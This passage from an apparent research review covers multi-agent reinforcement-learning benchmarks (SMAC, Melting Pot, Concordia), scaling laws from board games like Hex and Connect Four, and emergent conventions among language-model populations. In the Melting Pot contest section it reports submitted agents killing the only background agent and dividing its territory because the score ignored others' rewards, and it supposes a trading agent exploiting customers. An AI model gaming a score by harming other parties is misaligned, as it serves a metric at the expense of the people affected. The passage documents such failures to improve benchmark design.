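They trained blind versions of two leading methods, MAPPO and QMIX. QMIX is a relative of Q-learning that combines the agents' separate value estimates into one for the team. The blind policies received only the time step number and the agent's identity. Training still had access to the full state, as usual, but the policies could not use it to choose actions.

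On several maps, including one with 24 units on each side, blind MAPPO did as well as the normal version. On others, such as one with 27 soldiers against 30, it did much worse than the normal version but still had a high win rate. It learned nothing on a map with two large units against 64 small ones, where blind QMIX did well. At least one of the two blind methods learned a good policy on all but four maps. The corridor map with the six fighters was one of those four.

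Ellis and colleagues also checked how much QMIX's value estimates depended on what was happening in the battle. They trained a second network to reproduce the estimates from the time step alone, and its error was only 5 to 10% of the average value for most of an episode. The agents had learned real tactics, but often as a fixed routine that didn't require them to react to the enemy or to each other.

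SMACv2 makes memorised routines useless by randomising unit types and starting positions before each battle. It also gives each unit type its true sight and attack ranges from StarCraft, with a minimum attack range, whereas SMAC used the same ranges for all units. Blind agents couldn't learn a good policy on any of the new maps. Normal agents won roughly half of the evenly matched battles but very few of those that pitted 20 units against 23.

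Randomness alone did not create a need for teamwork. Partial information makes coordination hard only when one agent sees something that another needs, doesn't know and can't work out. Ellis and colleagues therefore added an optional rule for battles of six against five. The first agent to spot an enemy can always see it when it is in range, but each of the others can see it in range only with probability p. The learning methods won nearly every battle in some cases when p was 1, but struggled to reach even a modest win rate when p was 0.

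SMAC's history suggests that "complex" in the foundation's condition should in practice mean that an agent can't score well without the ability the benchmark is supposed to test, however many units or rules the game has. Small RL agents are well suited to checking this. If a language model lost with the battlefield hidden from its prompt, that would show only that this particular model can't win without seeing it. Training an agent specifically to win under that restriction gives a much better idea of whether any agent could.

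Social dilemmas can have the same flaw. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) found evidence that agents did not need memory in a grid-world version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that had too little randomness, so its designers scattered the coins at random. Cooperation between agents without memory would not be evidence of reciprocity.

### Unfamiliar partners in Melting Pot

All SMAC agents share one goal, so neither version of SMAC covers mixed motives, as *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) points out. Melting Pot does, and much of its difficulty comes from the other players. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) separates the physical world of a game, called the substrate, from the other agents in it, called the background population. A test scenario combines the two. Designers may train their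 agents in the substrate as much as they like, but the agents never meet the background population before the test.

The members of that population are RL agents too. In Clean Up, for example, one of them cleans the river only when others are cleaning. Leibo and colleagues trained these agents by rewarding them for particular events in the game, then used simple code to chain the resulting behaviours together. In some scenarios the tested agents are the majority and have to cope with a few unfamiliar agents, while in others a tested agent joins an existing group and has to fit in with its conventions. The score is the average reward of the tested agents.

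These tests revealed failures that did not show up in training scores. In Stag Hunt, two kinds of agent trained to maximise the group's reward did about as well among themselves as selfish versions did, but with strangers they scored much closer to random play. They had met only cooperators in training, and defectors could easily exploit them. In Clean Up, however, only agents trained on the group's reward learned to do significantly better than random.

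A 2023 contest sponsored by the Cooperative AI Foundation tested this design in competition. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that 23 teams reached the final evaluation, which used four substrates and 51 scenarios whose code the teams had never seen. Eight teams beat the best earlier baseline. The winning entry was a set of hand-written programs, one for each substrate, with rules for finding paths, avoiding opponents' beams and telling teammates from strangers.

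Many of the best entries earned high rewards while the background agents they played with did badly. In one recorded match, two submitted agents killed the only background agent and then divided the territory. The score encouraged this because it left out the background agents' rewards. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that they should have used several measures of social welfare, and that ranking teams separately on each substrate would have stopped a team from winning by doing very well on only a few. They also suspect that more intricate rules would have given trained agents a larger advantage over hand-written ones.

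*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) later tried to estimate each entry's abilities. The organisers had labelled every scenario with the kinds of cooperation it required, such as reciprocity or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues fitted a statistical model that gave each entry a probability of meeting each of these demands, and a separate probability of success when the demand was absent. The top entries stood out mainly for their success where demands were absent, and some low-scoring entries seemed better at reciprocity and conventions. The estimates are rough, because few scenarios tested some of the abilities and the analysis kept only seven of the 16 labels, but they fit with what the organisers saw in the recordings.

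High cooperation did not bring a high score in Multi-Agent Craftax either. In a version where a miner, a forager and a warrior depend on each other for supplies, Al Omari and colleagues found that MAPPO agents traded the most but earned the lowest total reward of the three methods tested. A benchmark for cooperation therefore needs to measure it directly. Guo and colleagues provide a direct measure for each of their games, such as the number of river squares cleaned or apples left to regrow.

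In 2026 *Molten Pot* moved five of these substrates to offline learning, in which an agent learns only from recorded play. The benchmark has 47 scenarios and about a terabyte of recordings. In its easiest setting, the agent trains and plays with the same fixed population. A second setting mixes recordings from all the scenarios of a substrate, and a third tests the agent in social situations that were missing from its data.

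According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026), which announced a seminar on work by Claude Formanek of the University of Cape Town, existing algorithms may earn high returns but often fail when the social dynamics shift, a problem it calls the "social robustness gap". The dynamics shift when, for example, roles change or partners require more cooperation before they reciprocate. Offline learners often do badly on any data unlike their training data, so part of the gap may be unrelated to social ability. The gap is still useful evidence for the larger question, because a language model also learns much of its behaviour from a fixed record of what others did.

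### Starting with language

The successor to the Melting Pot contest, held at NeurIPS 2024, did not use small networks. It used Concordia, a simulator in which agents describe in words what they want to do and a game master determines what happens. Smith and colleagues kept Melting Pot's division into substrates and background populations, with the tested agents sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority. The five substrates included haggling over fruit, workers deciding whether to strike, and two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders.

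Every team had to use the same language model, Gemma 2, and submitted only the code around it. The teams developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested them in 14 unseen scenarios with new partners, times and places. The 25 teams' agents averaged 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible score in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Only five agents were clearly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. Scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation or following conventions were especially hard.

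These scores come from a small 2024 model and don't show the limit of what language models can do now. Several participants said that their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios, which suggests overfitting, as in Melting Pot. The model also sometimes produced meaningless output, which makes it harder to tell a failure to cooperate from a failure to play at all.

Concordia shows that a benchmark for cooperation with strangers can start with language models when it tests abilities such as persuasion, which small networks without language can't attempt. But it also draws heavily on earlier RL work. It uses Melting Pot's method of testing agents on unseen partners almost unchanged, even though Melting Pot's scores have little bearing on how Gemma 2 bargains. An applicant could reasonably argue that an RL stage is worth funding because it will improve the design of the test, even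 if its scores predict nothing about language models.

### Saturation

A benchmark that starts with RL may be saturated before anyone gets to the second stage, with scores so close to the maximum that they no longer distinguish between good agents. Most popular SMAC maps were saturated within about two years. Saturation can happen much faster now. The strongest learning agent in MARL-BattleGrounds lost to all three of the game's scripted opponents after 40 million training steps, but won 579 of 600 games against them after 250 million. At the speed Hawili and colleagues report, 250 million steps take a little over four hours on one GPU.

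The Cooperative AI Foundation suggests a sliding scale of difficulty as one remedy. For example, lowering the probability p in SMACv2's optional rule makes the same battle harder. Hawili and colleagues plan a monthly tournament in which new entries play the strongest earlier ones, so the opposition should improve along with the field. The ratings have no maximum, but they are relative, so a field of poor cooperators would still have a winner. It therefore helps that the benchmark also has eight fixed endgame puzzles, each with a known winning line. No system tested so far has solved any of them.

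Low scores from RL agents are weak evidence that a benchmark will last. MAPPO earned less than 15% of the maximum reward in the version of Multi-Agent Craftax without special roles, where the difficulties include exploring a large world and long-delayed rewards. A language model trained on guides to similar games might handle much of this easily. The only way to know is to test one, which is another reason to run a pilot at the start.

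A saturated benchmark can no longer rank methods, but it can still be useful for studying behaviour. For example, if small agents become more aggressive whenever a resource is scarce, that result is as informative as before even if every method now earns the maximum reward when the resource is plentiful.

### Hand-crafted features

Many fast benchmarks give agents information that a person has already processed for them. A SMAC agent receives a list of the distance, position, health and type of each unit in sight, rather than a picture of the battle. By default, it also earns rewards for damage and kills as well as for winning. Melting Pot agents see coloured pixels, but SocialJax replaces these with a small grid of numbers. A method that works on such input may not work on messier input.

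A good reply is that raw input can make it hard to tell whether agents fail at the social problem or the visual one. One team in the Melting Pot contest converted images into a simpler description of the game, and its agents misjudged what their opponents were doing partly because the conversion got colours wrong. Those agents' scores therefore depend on both how well they perceive the game and how well they cooperate. Language-model agents usually depend on prepared input too, since someone has to decide what the text description of a game includes. Al Omari and colleagues offer their game both as images and as a list of features, so researchers can check whether a result depends on the format.

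Features undermine a benchmark when they give away the answer. SMAC gives each agent a list of its legal actions, and attacking an enemy is legal only when that enemy is in range. When Ellis and colleagues first hid enemies from some of the agents in *SMACv2*, it made little difference to the results. The agents could still use the list to see which enemies were close enough to shoot, so they didn't need to learn it from each other. The researchers found a large gap between teams that could see every enemy in range and teams that could not only after they removed the list.

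## Extrapolating from small games and small networks to large ones

The simplest way to test whether a small environment predicts a larger one is to make the same game bigger and train the same kind of agent on it. Board games suit this well because adding a row to the board doesn't change the rules. Some also have programs that play perfectly, so researchers know how good the best possible agent would be. Most of the evidence comes from one learning method, AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017.

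### How AlphaZero learns and how Elo measures strength

AlphaZero starts from random weights and learns a two-player game purely through self-play. Its neural network takes the board as input and has two outputs: v, an estimate of the result between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win, and p, a probability for each move. The program doesn't play directly from p. Before each move it searches a tree of possible continuations, and at every branching point it follows the move a with the highest value of

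Q(s, a) + c · p(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)), with the sum over all moves b

Here Q is the average of v over the positions already searched beyond that move, N is the number of times the search has tried that move, and c is a constant. The second term is larger for moves with a high p and few tries, and it shrinks as the search goes on. After a fixed number of passes, the program picks its move with probabilities π that depend on how often the search tried each one.

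Once the game has ended with result z, training adjusts the network to reduce

L = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

This moves v towards the actual result and p towards the moves that the search favoured. The search plays better than the network alone, so the network always has a slightly stronger player to imitate.

An agent's win rate depends on its opponents, so researchers usually report an Elo rating, a system that comes from human chess. It gives each player a number r such that player i's expected score against player j, counting a draw as half a win, is

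Eᵢ = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

In the Elo system, a player rated 400 points above its opponent should score ten times as much, or about 91% of the total score. Only differences between ratings matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Elo also assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. That assumption fails completely in a game like rock-paper-scissors, which makes the ratings useless there.

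### Forecasting larger Hex boards

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero models to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombic board and the first to connect their two sides wins. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, and the networks from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. All the training took about 500 GPU-hours. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them with about 700 million matches. The rating of perfect play was set to zero using MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

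For each board, Jones took the best rating that any agent reached with a given amount of training compute. These frontiers had the same shape on every board: flat at first, while agents played no better than at random, then a steady climb, then flat again at perfect play. Jones fitted all of them with one five-parameter formula, where b is the width of the board and C is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training:

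plateau = 570 − 270b

incline = 510 log₁₀C − 430b − 4,400

Elo = incline, but never below the plateau or above 0

A tenfold increase in compute raises an agent's rating by about 500 Elo while the agent is on the incline. An extra row lowers the rating by 430 Elo at the same compute, and making up for that takes 10^(430/510), or about seven times as much compute.

Suppose a researcher has trained a perfect player on a 5×5 board and wants one for 9×9. Setting the incline to zero gives about 7 trillion operations for the small board. Four more rows multiply this by 7⁴, or about 2,400, so the larger board needs roughly 16 quadrillion operations, though it has only about three times as many cells.

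Jones then fitted the formula to the smaller boards alone and compared its predictions with the frontiers on larger ones. They were accurate, and the error fell exponentially as Jones added more small boards. This is strong evidence, because extrapolating a quantity is the most ambitious kind of prediction. But Jones had tried several shapes of curve before choosing this one, which made the test somewhat easier than predicting results on an untested board. The study stops at 9×9 because MoHex can't play perfectly on anything larger.

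The exact multiplier is less certain than the shape of the curve. Jones worried that the ratings might depend on which agents were in the pool, so he rated every agent again using only its games against one top player. The new frontiers were noisier but looked much the same. But the fit to them implies that each extra row needs 9.6 times as much compute, not seven times. Over four rows, that raises the multiplier from about 2,400 to about 8,600.

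Jones also noticed that an agent with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two thirds of the time. A simple model in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins, gives the same figure. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses this kind of independent sampling as a reference for language-model agents, since it gains exactly 400 Elo for every tenfold increase in compute. The match is only approximate, because the fitted slope for Hex is a bit steeper and implies a win rate of about 71%.

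Performance also depends on the compute used during play. On the 9×9 board, with ten times more training compute, search per move could be cut by a factor of about fifteen without losing strength. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), the same network was rated 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move and 1,658 without search. Comparisons between small and large systems should therefore account for how much compute each uses before acting.

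### Connect Four, Pentago and a possible shared law

Forecasting results for a compute-intensive game would take many runs of that game if each game had its own slope, but far fewer if several games shared one. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, looked for a shared slope in Connect Four and Pentago. Pentago, in which players try to line up five marbles on a board whose quarters rotate, offers up to 288 moves per turn, compared with at most seven in Connect Four.

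They first rewrote Elo in terms of a playing strength γ, where r = 400 log₁₀ γ and player i's expected score is γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ). If a rating rises by a fixed amount c for every tenfold increase in some resource X, then γ is proportional to X^α, with α = c/400. A straight line on an Elo chart is therefore a power law in playing strength, and it predicts match results directly:

Eᵢ = 1 / (1 + (Xⱼ/Xᵢ)^α)

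Neumann and Gros trained networks of many sizes with six random seeds each, producing 1,326 agents to rate in Connect Four and 714 in Pentago. Playing strength followed a power law in the number of network parameters when compute was plentiful, and in compute when the network was the best size for the available compute. These power laws held until agents came close to perfect play.

The best network size for a given compute budget also follows from the two laws. In Connect Four, strength grows as N^0.88 with network size N and as C^0.55 with compute C, so the best size grows as C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.62. With ten times the compute, the network should be about four times as large. The networks that did best at each budget matched this prediction in both games.

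| Game | Size exponent | Compute exponent | Exponent for best network size | Expected score with twice the opponent's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four (Neumann and Gros) | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 59% |
| Pentago (Neumann and Gros) | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 59% |
| Oware (Neumann and Gros) | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 56% |
| Hex (Jones) | – | about 1.3 | – | 71% |

Because the exponents for Connect Four and Pentago were nearly identical, Neumann and Gros suggested that games might fall into "universality classes" with common exponents. If they do, a researcher could measure the exponent in the game of a class that needs the least compute and apply it to the one that needs the most.

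The evidence for such classes is thin, though. Connect Four and Pentago shared a learning algorithm, a type of network and nearly all their training settings. Hex has a compute exponent more than twice as large, and Neumann and Gros could not say why. The difference might come from the game, or from Jones making networks deeper as well as wider. The board game Oware has lower exponents, but its agents were still improving when training stopped, so its true size exponent is probably higher.

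AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, DeepMind's systems for Go, chess and shogi, do not fit the curve either. The law for Connect Four and Pentago implies that their networks were up to a hundred times too small for the compute used to train them. Results from the small games alone cannot show whether DeepMind trained networks that were too small or the law does not apply to larger games and other types of network.

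### When larger networks got worse

The largest Oware networks were weaker than medium-sized ones. Lack of capacity can't explain this, since a large network can represent any strategy that a smaller one can. Neumann and Gros first suspected the program's board encoding. Their next paper, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), found the same reversal in Checkers and proposed a different explanation, based on how often each position occurs in training.

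In Connect Four and Pentago, players only add pieces. The number of possible positions grows with every turn, so the positions that come up most often are openings. Players of Oware and Checkers remove pieces until hardly any are left, and many games pass through the same few endings. There are only 992 ways to place two kings on a Checkers board, for example. As a result, some endings are among the most frequent positions in the training set.

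Neumann and Gros found that networks learn frequent positions best. In Oware, the hundred or so most frequent positions are all openings, but endings make up more than 80% of the positions ranked below them. Smaller networks predicted openings well and endings badly, while larger ones were better on endings but worse on openings. The improvement on endings doesn't make up for the loss on openings, because the search can solve most endings without the network's help, while a mistake in the opening does serious harm.

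The largest network had learned the openings and then forgotten them. Its error on early positions fell at first, levelled off, and rose towards the end of training, while its error on late positions kept falling. Neumann and Gros suspect this happens because the value of an opening changes as both players improve, whereas the result of a nearly finished game is already settled. A network that has to keep revising its estimates can lose some of its ability to learn, and more of its remaining capacity then goes to the endings, whose values are stable.

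The mechanism is still a hypothesis. Removing late positions from the training data did not solve the problem, and the pattern was harder to see in Checkers. With only two games of each kind, the link to endings could also be a coincidence. It is clear, though, that strength rose steadily as the networks grew and then fell abruptly. Someone who had trained only the smaller networks would have confidently forecast further improvement.

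A small run is enough to check for this risk, since it shows how often late positions recur. More generally, a good fit among small networks does little to rule out a problem that only large networks have. Even if the trend does not reverse, a larger network may be no stronger. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, a network enlarged from a smaller one regained the smaller one's strength but did not exceed it in the training time available.

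### Newer tests of prediction

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier reinforcement learning studies did little to test their scaling laws on larger training runs. They focused on such tests, but with single agents. Their two games were Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, the single-player relative of Multi-Agent Craftax. To create Elo ratings, they gave two agents the same set of game worlds and counted the higher score in each world as a win.

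Laws fitted to small runs predicted the ratings of runs with ten times more compute to within about 6 percentage points of win rate. With a hundred times more compute, the error was about 11 points, and in both games the agents were weaker than predicted. The average score per episode was much harder to extrapolate, and in Craftax the laws for it did not fit even the small runs well. A benchmark may therefore seem unpredictable only because of the measure its designers chose.

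Behaviour in Craftax changed much less smoothly than strength did. At low budgets the agents mostly learned to fight enemies. At higher budgets they found the dungeon entrance, which earned more, and largely stopped fighting. Around this point a larger network fell behind a smaller one it had been beating, then overtook it again at a higher budget. A researcher who used the lowest-budget runs to predict aggression would have expected more fighting, even though the overall trend in strength held. Zheng and colleagues also warn that some environments may not have a scaling law at all.

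All of these forecasts assume that the learning method stays the same. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents a new method for Stratego, a board game in which players can't see which of the opponent's pieces is which. An earlier industrial project had spent millions of dollars on computation without surpassing the best humans. Sokota and colleagues trained an agent for a few thousand dollars, about a 500th of the earlier training run's compute cost, and it beat the most decorated human player with 15 wins, four draws and one loss. A forecast based on the older method would have greatly overestimated the compute needed.

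Sokota and colleagues call Elo "useful but flawed" for Stratego. Good players have to randomise, which makes the gaps between players look smaller in some pairings than in others. In Hex, both players see the whole board, so Jones's curves may be clean partly because the game is unusually convenient.

Small games can also mislead researchers about which method is best. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) argue that the tiny games common in this field test the wrong skill. In a toy version of poker, an agent meets the same few situations repeatedly and has to learn almost exact probabilities for each. In a large game, it has to play well in a vast number of situations it has never seen. They therefore compared methods on five mid-sized games with millions of possible situations, including versions of tic-tac-toe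 and Hex with hidden moves.

They measured exploitability, which is how much a policy loses on average to the opponent best suited to beat it. Over 7,000 training runs, specialised game-theoretic methods failed to outperform ordinary policy-gradient learning. Results in larger games fit this finding. Sokota and colleagues used a policy-gradient method for Stratego, and *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* reports that plain policy-gradient self-play reached first place on the game's public ladder. That agent also won 22 of 23 games against an earlier one that had trained with a population of opponents and extra rewards. The rival systems came from other projects with different budgets, so these comparisons are not controlled, but the results are what one would expect if the ranking carried over to larger games.

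Training length can also change a ranking. In the Generals.io experiments, agents that received extra rewards for intermediate progress led those rewarded only for winning by 150 Elo after one day of training, but by 90 after two. The final agent, which was the strongest, trained on about ten times as much data without any extra rewards, so a short comparison would have favoured a technique it did not need.

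### Why skill is easier to extrapolate than cooperation

Most of these results come from two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Every equilibrium in such a game gives a player the same expected payoff, so there is a fixed standard of perfect play. More compute brings agents closer to that standard, and a single number can measure the remaining gap. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) observes that most self-play successes have come in such games, whereas driving involves many agents whose interests are only partly opposed.

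Elo can be misleading in a social dilemma. If the winner of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma match with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 is whoever scores more in total, a player who always defects can never lose, because its partner never scores more than it does in any round. It beats the trigger strategy by the five points it gains in the first round, and would have an excellent rating. But two such players score 1 point each per round, while two trigger players score 3 each, so Elo could rise smoothly while cooperation collapses.

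Conventions cause a different problem. Suppose one group of driving agents learns to keep left and another learns to keep right. With more compute, each group will follow its own rule more reliably, but this won't help them share a road. We also can't tell from a small run which side a larger run will settle on, because both are equally good and, as in the Stag Hunt, the end point depends on where learning starts.

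The techniques behind the Stratego agent also set new records in Hanabi, a fully cooperative card game, so methods for improving skill can work outside zero-sum games. However, the Hanabi agents learned by playing with copies of themselves, and agents in Melting Pot that did well with familiar partners often did badly with strangers. A high Hanabi score is therefore weak evidence that an agent will cooperate well with partners other than its own copies.

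A rising rating may be a poor guide to consequences even if it forecasts skill. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that chess engines can keep gaining strength long after they can beat any human, but these further gains no longer change the result of a match against a person. Similarly, the skill level at which a trading agent becomes able to exploit its customers matters more for judging that risk than how steeply its rating rises.

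Studies that measured cooperation at several scales, mostly by adding agents, have had mixed results. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), the cooperation rate fell from 0.73 with 10 agents to 0.40 with 30 and 0.34 with 60, although the larger groups might have needed longer training. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that cooperation collapsed in the same way in much larger populations. In *s³* (2026), swarms of language-model agents trained on a shared reward kept an advantage over independent agents with matching training and token budgets, even when the swarms grew beyond their training size.

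Benchmark designers could also apply Jones's procedure to cooperation. They would build the same social dilemma in several sizes, fit a curve to the cooperation rates in the smaller ones, and predict the rate in the largest before running it. A failed prediction would be a good reason not to extrapolate further. A successful one would support forecasts for somewhat larger versions with the same kind of learner, but not for language models, which differ from these agents in how they learn as well as in size.

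## What changes as the number of agents grows

Many benchmarks have between two and ten agents, while the systems that funders worry about may have thousands. Some effects of adding agents are only statistical. Chance matters less in a large group, just as the share of heads is steadier over a thousand coin tosses than over ten. But adding agents can also change each agent's situation. An agent may meet more partners, have more to read or have less influence on the result, and in a market an extra seller changes what the others gain by cutting their prices. Small experiments are a much better guide to large systems when each agent's situation stays the same.

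### Languages that networks invent

In emergent communication, neural networks invent a code because they need one to earn reward, usually in a speaker-listener game. In *On the Role of Population Heterogeneity in Emergent Communication* (Rita, Strub and colleagues, 2022), the speaker sees an object with four attributes, each with four possible values. It sends up to ten symbols from an alphabet of 20, which mean nothing at first, and the listener tries to reconstruct the object from them. Reinforcement learning makes the speaker more likely to repeat messages that worked, while the listener learns directly from the right answer. A fifth of the 256 possible objects never appear in training. Agents can still describe these if their code is compositional, with reusable parts for the different attributes.

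Larger groups of people tend to develop more systematic languages in communication games. To see whether neural networks do the same, Rita and colleagues created equal numbers of speakers and listeners and paired them at random at every step. Adding agents did not make the language more compositional or the speakers' messages more similar, and if anything, accuracy on unseen objects fell.

They suspected that the agents were too alike, so they gave each one its own learning speed. Going from two speakers to 20 now made the code 22% more compositional on average, and the speakers' messages agreed almost completely. But the number of agents mattered mainly because it changed the mix of speeds. In separate tests with two speakers and two listeners, the code was better when speakers learned fast and listeners learned slowly, probably because the speakers then had an almost fixed target. A large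 group with random speeds is more likely to include some very slow listeners. The best group of four, with well-chosen speeds, had a better code than the large groups.

In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026), compositional codes appeared in 54% of runs with two agents and in every run with three or four. This result needs care because the agents divided a sequence of frames among themselves, so adding agents also reduced what each one saw. Longer messages alone can't explain the improvement, since a single sender with the same total message capacity as four agents succeeded in only 35% of runs.

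In *Drawing with Strangers* (Kim, 2026), agents trained in larger groups communicated much better with agents from other groups. The sender sees an image and draws a few straight strokes, and the receiver has to pick a matching image out of ten. Kim trained 16 separate groups of each size, stopping once a group's members understood each other 95% of the time on handwritten digits, and then paired senders with receivers from other groups. Agents that had trained only with themselves got 22.9% right, while agents from groups of 256 got 89.8%. Guessing would get 10%.

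A benchmark that tested only familiar partners would have missed the improvement with strangers, because every group had the same score on that test by design. The drawings from larger groups looked more like the original images, which gave separate groups something in common. Arbitrary symbols don't resemble what they represent, so the result may not extend to them. The improvement was also weaker on colour photographs, where success with strangers rose from 15.7% to 46.0% in groups of up to 64. Having many partners on only one side, such as one receiver with many senders, helped much less.

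In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) found very little change over a hundredfold increase in the number of agents. Their agents took turns speaking and listening, averaging about 100,000 interactions each.

| Agents | Successful interactions | Chance that two agents use the same symbol for a scene |
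|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 91.2% |
| 100 | 97.4% | 91.6% |
| 1,000 | 95.9% | 92.0% |

The small loss of success probably reflects how long a convention takes to spread through a larger population. Whether agents had fixed roles mattered far more than how many agents there were. When Toquebiau and colleagues split ten agents into permanent speakers and permanent listeners, the agents could reach 95% success on photographs of faces while agreeing on symbols only 16% of the time, compared with 74% for agents that did both. The listeners had learned each speaker's private language. That is feasible with five speakers but would be much harder with 500, so a strategy that scores well in a small group could fail in a larger one.

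### Language models agree on a name

Researchers use the naming game to study how a population can settle on a word without a leader. Andrea Baronchelli and colleagues published a minimal version in 2006, in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*. Every agent has a list of words for an object, which starts out empty. A round has these steps:

1. The program picks a speaker and a hearer at random.
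2. The speaker sends a random word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
3. If the hearer doesn't have that word, it adds it to its list.
4. If the hearer does have it, both agents delete every other word.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) replaced these simple agents with language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. In their main experiment, 24 copies of a model choose among ten letters. The program pairs two of them at random and gives each a prompt with the rules, the letters in random order and a record of its last five rounds. Both gain 100 points if they choose the same letter and lose 50 if they don't. The prompt doesn't mention a wider population, so the agents aren't instructed to agree with anyone but their current partner.

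Most early rounds failed. Several letters competed until every agent used the same one. Three of the four models had a shared convention by about round 15, and only Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. The minimal naming game, whose agents contain no neural network, produced a success curve that closely followed those of the language models. Populations of 200 also reached consensus in a similar number of population rounds, though each round includes more pairings when there are more agents.

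The drift towards one convention carried over between very different kinds of agent and from 24 agents to 200. Barrie and Törnberg object that the models may know the game from their training data, and that deleting all but the winning word makes consensus almost automatic (*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, 2025). Flint Ashery's team defended its findings in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). The objection about deletion seems weak, because the language models could choose any of the ten letters in every round. Familiarity with the game is harder to rule out, and it might explain why the models coordinate so readily. It matters less for predicting the effect of adding agents, because a model that recognises the game among 24 agents would see the same kind of prompt among 200.

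The simple theory predicted other features of the language-model populations less well. It assumes that all names are equally likely to become the convention, but each language model was biased towards some names. Flint Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used a rival name, to see how many it would take to overturn an established convention. Earlier theoretical models had predicted that this critical mass would be 10% to 40% of the population. With language models it ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the name.

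### A biased group with unbiased members

The favourites sometimes reflect what each model tends to choose on its own. When the whole alphabet is available, most agents choose A in their first round, so A becomes the favourite. But Flint Ashery and colleagues also found favourites among names that the agents had chosen equally often at first.

In one case, agents running Llama 3.1 chose between Q and M. They picked M 50.8% of the time in the first round and 48.7% in the second, rates statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. By the third round, each agent has a history of two games and responds to the two names in it differently. If the model treated both names alike, swapping Q and M in the history would also swap its choice, and the last two columns of this table would match.

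| History before the third round | Chance of choosing M | Chance of choosing Q if the names in the history are swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Played Q and met M, then played M and met Q | 54.9% | 15.2% |
| Matched on Q, then played Q and met M | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Played Q and met M, then matched on M | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Matched on Q twice | 1.1% | 0.1% |

The biggest difference is in the first row. After two failures, an agent is more likely to choose M whichever name it tried first. Averaged over all eight histories, the chance of choosing M is 56.3%. Agents therefore meet M more often in later rounds, which makes M more likely to succeed and be chosen again.

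The group's bias comes from its members, but testing one agent with an empty memory can't reveal it. A researcher would have to test the same agent with many different histories. This is practical for two names and a memory of five rounds, because there are only 1,365 possible histories.

### From two agents to ten thousand

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) extracted the probability of each choice for every possible history from four models. They then simulated populations by looking up these probabilities in a table instead of calling the models. The results closely matched choices the models generated directly.

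In tests with 11 pairs of words, interaction between agents strengthened some individual preferences, reversed others, and created preferences where there had been none. Individual agents of all four models showed almost no preference between "her" and "his", but populations of two models converged on "her" and populations of the other two on "his". Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay" when tested alone, but populations of six or more favoured "gay".

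As populations grew, the favoured word won more often. Above a certain size, it won every run that reached consensus. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the pair of words.

Luck can matter a lot in a small group and hardly at all in a large one. Suppose each agent first picks one of two words by tossing a coin, and the favoured word wins unless fewer than 45% of agents start with it. With 24 agents, the other word wins 27% of the time. With 200 agents this falls to about 7%, and with 1,000 to less than 0.1%. The agents behave the same way in every group, but an experimenter would see the result vary between runs with 24 agents and almost always be the same with 1,000.

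For very large populations, Flint and colleagues replaced the individual agents with an equation for the share xₖ of agents whose memory is in state k:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j), summed over all states i and j

Here Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after playing one in state j. The approach is called mean-field theory because it uses the average composition of the population and ignores chance differences in who meets whom. Researchers can use it to find which outcomes are stable before running a large simulation. For most pairs of words, either only consensus on the favoured word was stable, or consensus on either word was stable and the starting point determined which one the population reached.

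The equation also accounted for the exceptions. Large Llama populations often failed to agree on "less" or "more", and the equation showed that neither consensus was stable. A small population could still reach agreement by chance. Extrapolating from it would then wrongly predict that a large population will form a convention, which is a more serious error than getting the odds wrong.

### When every agent reads the whole group

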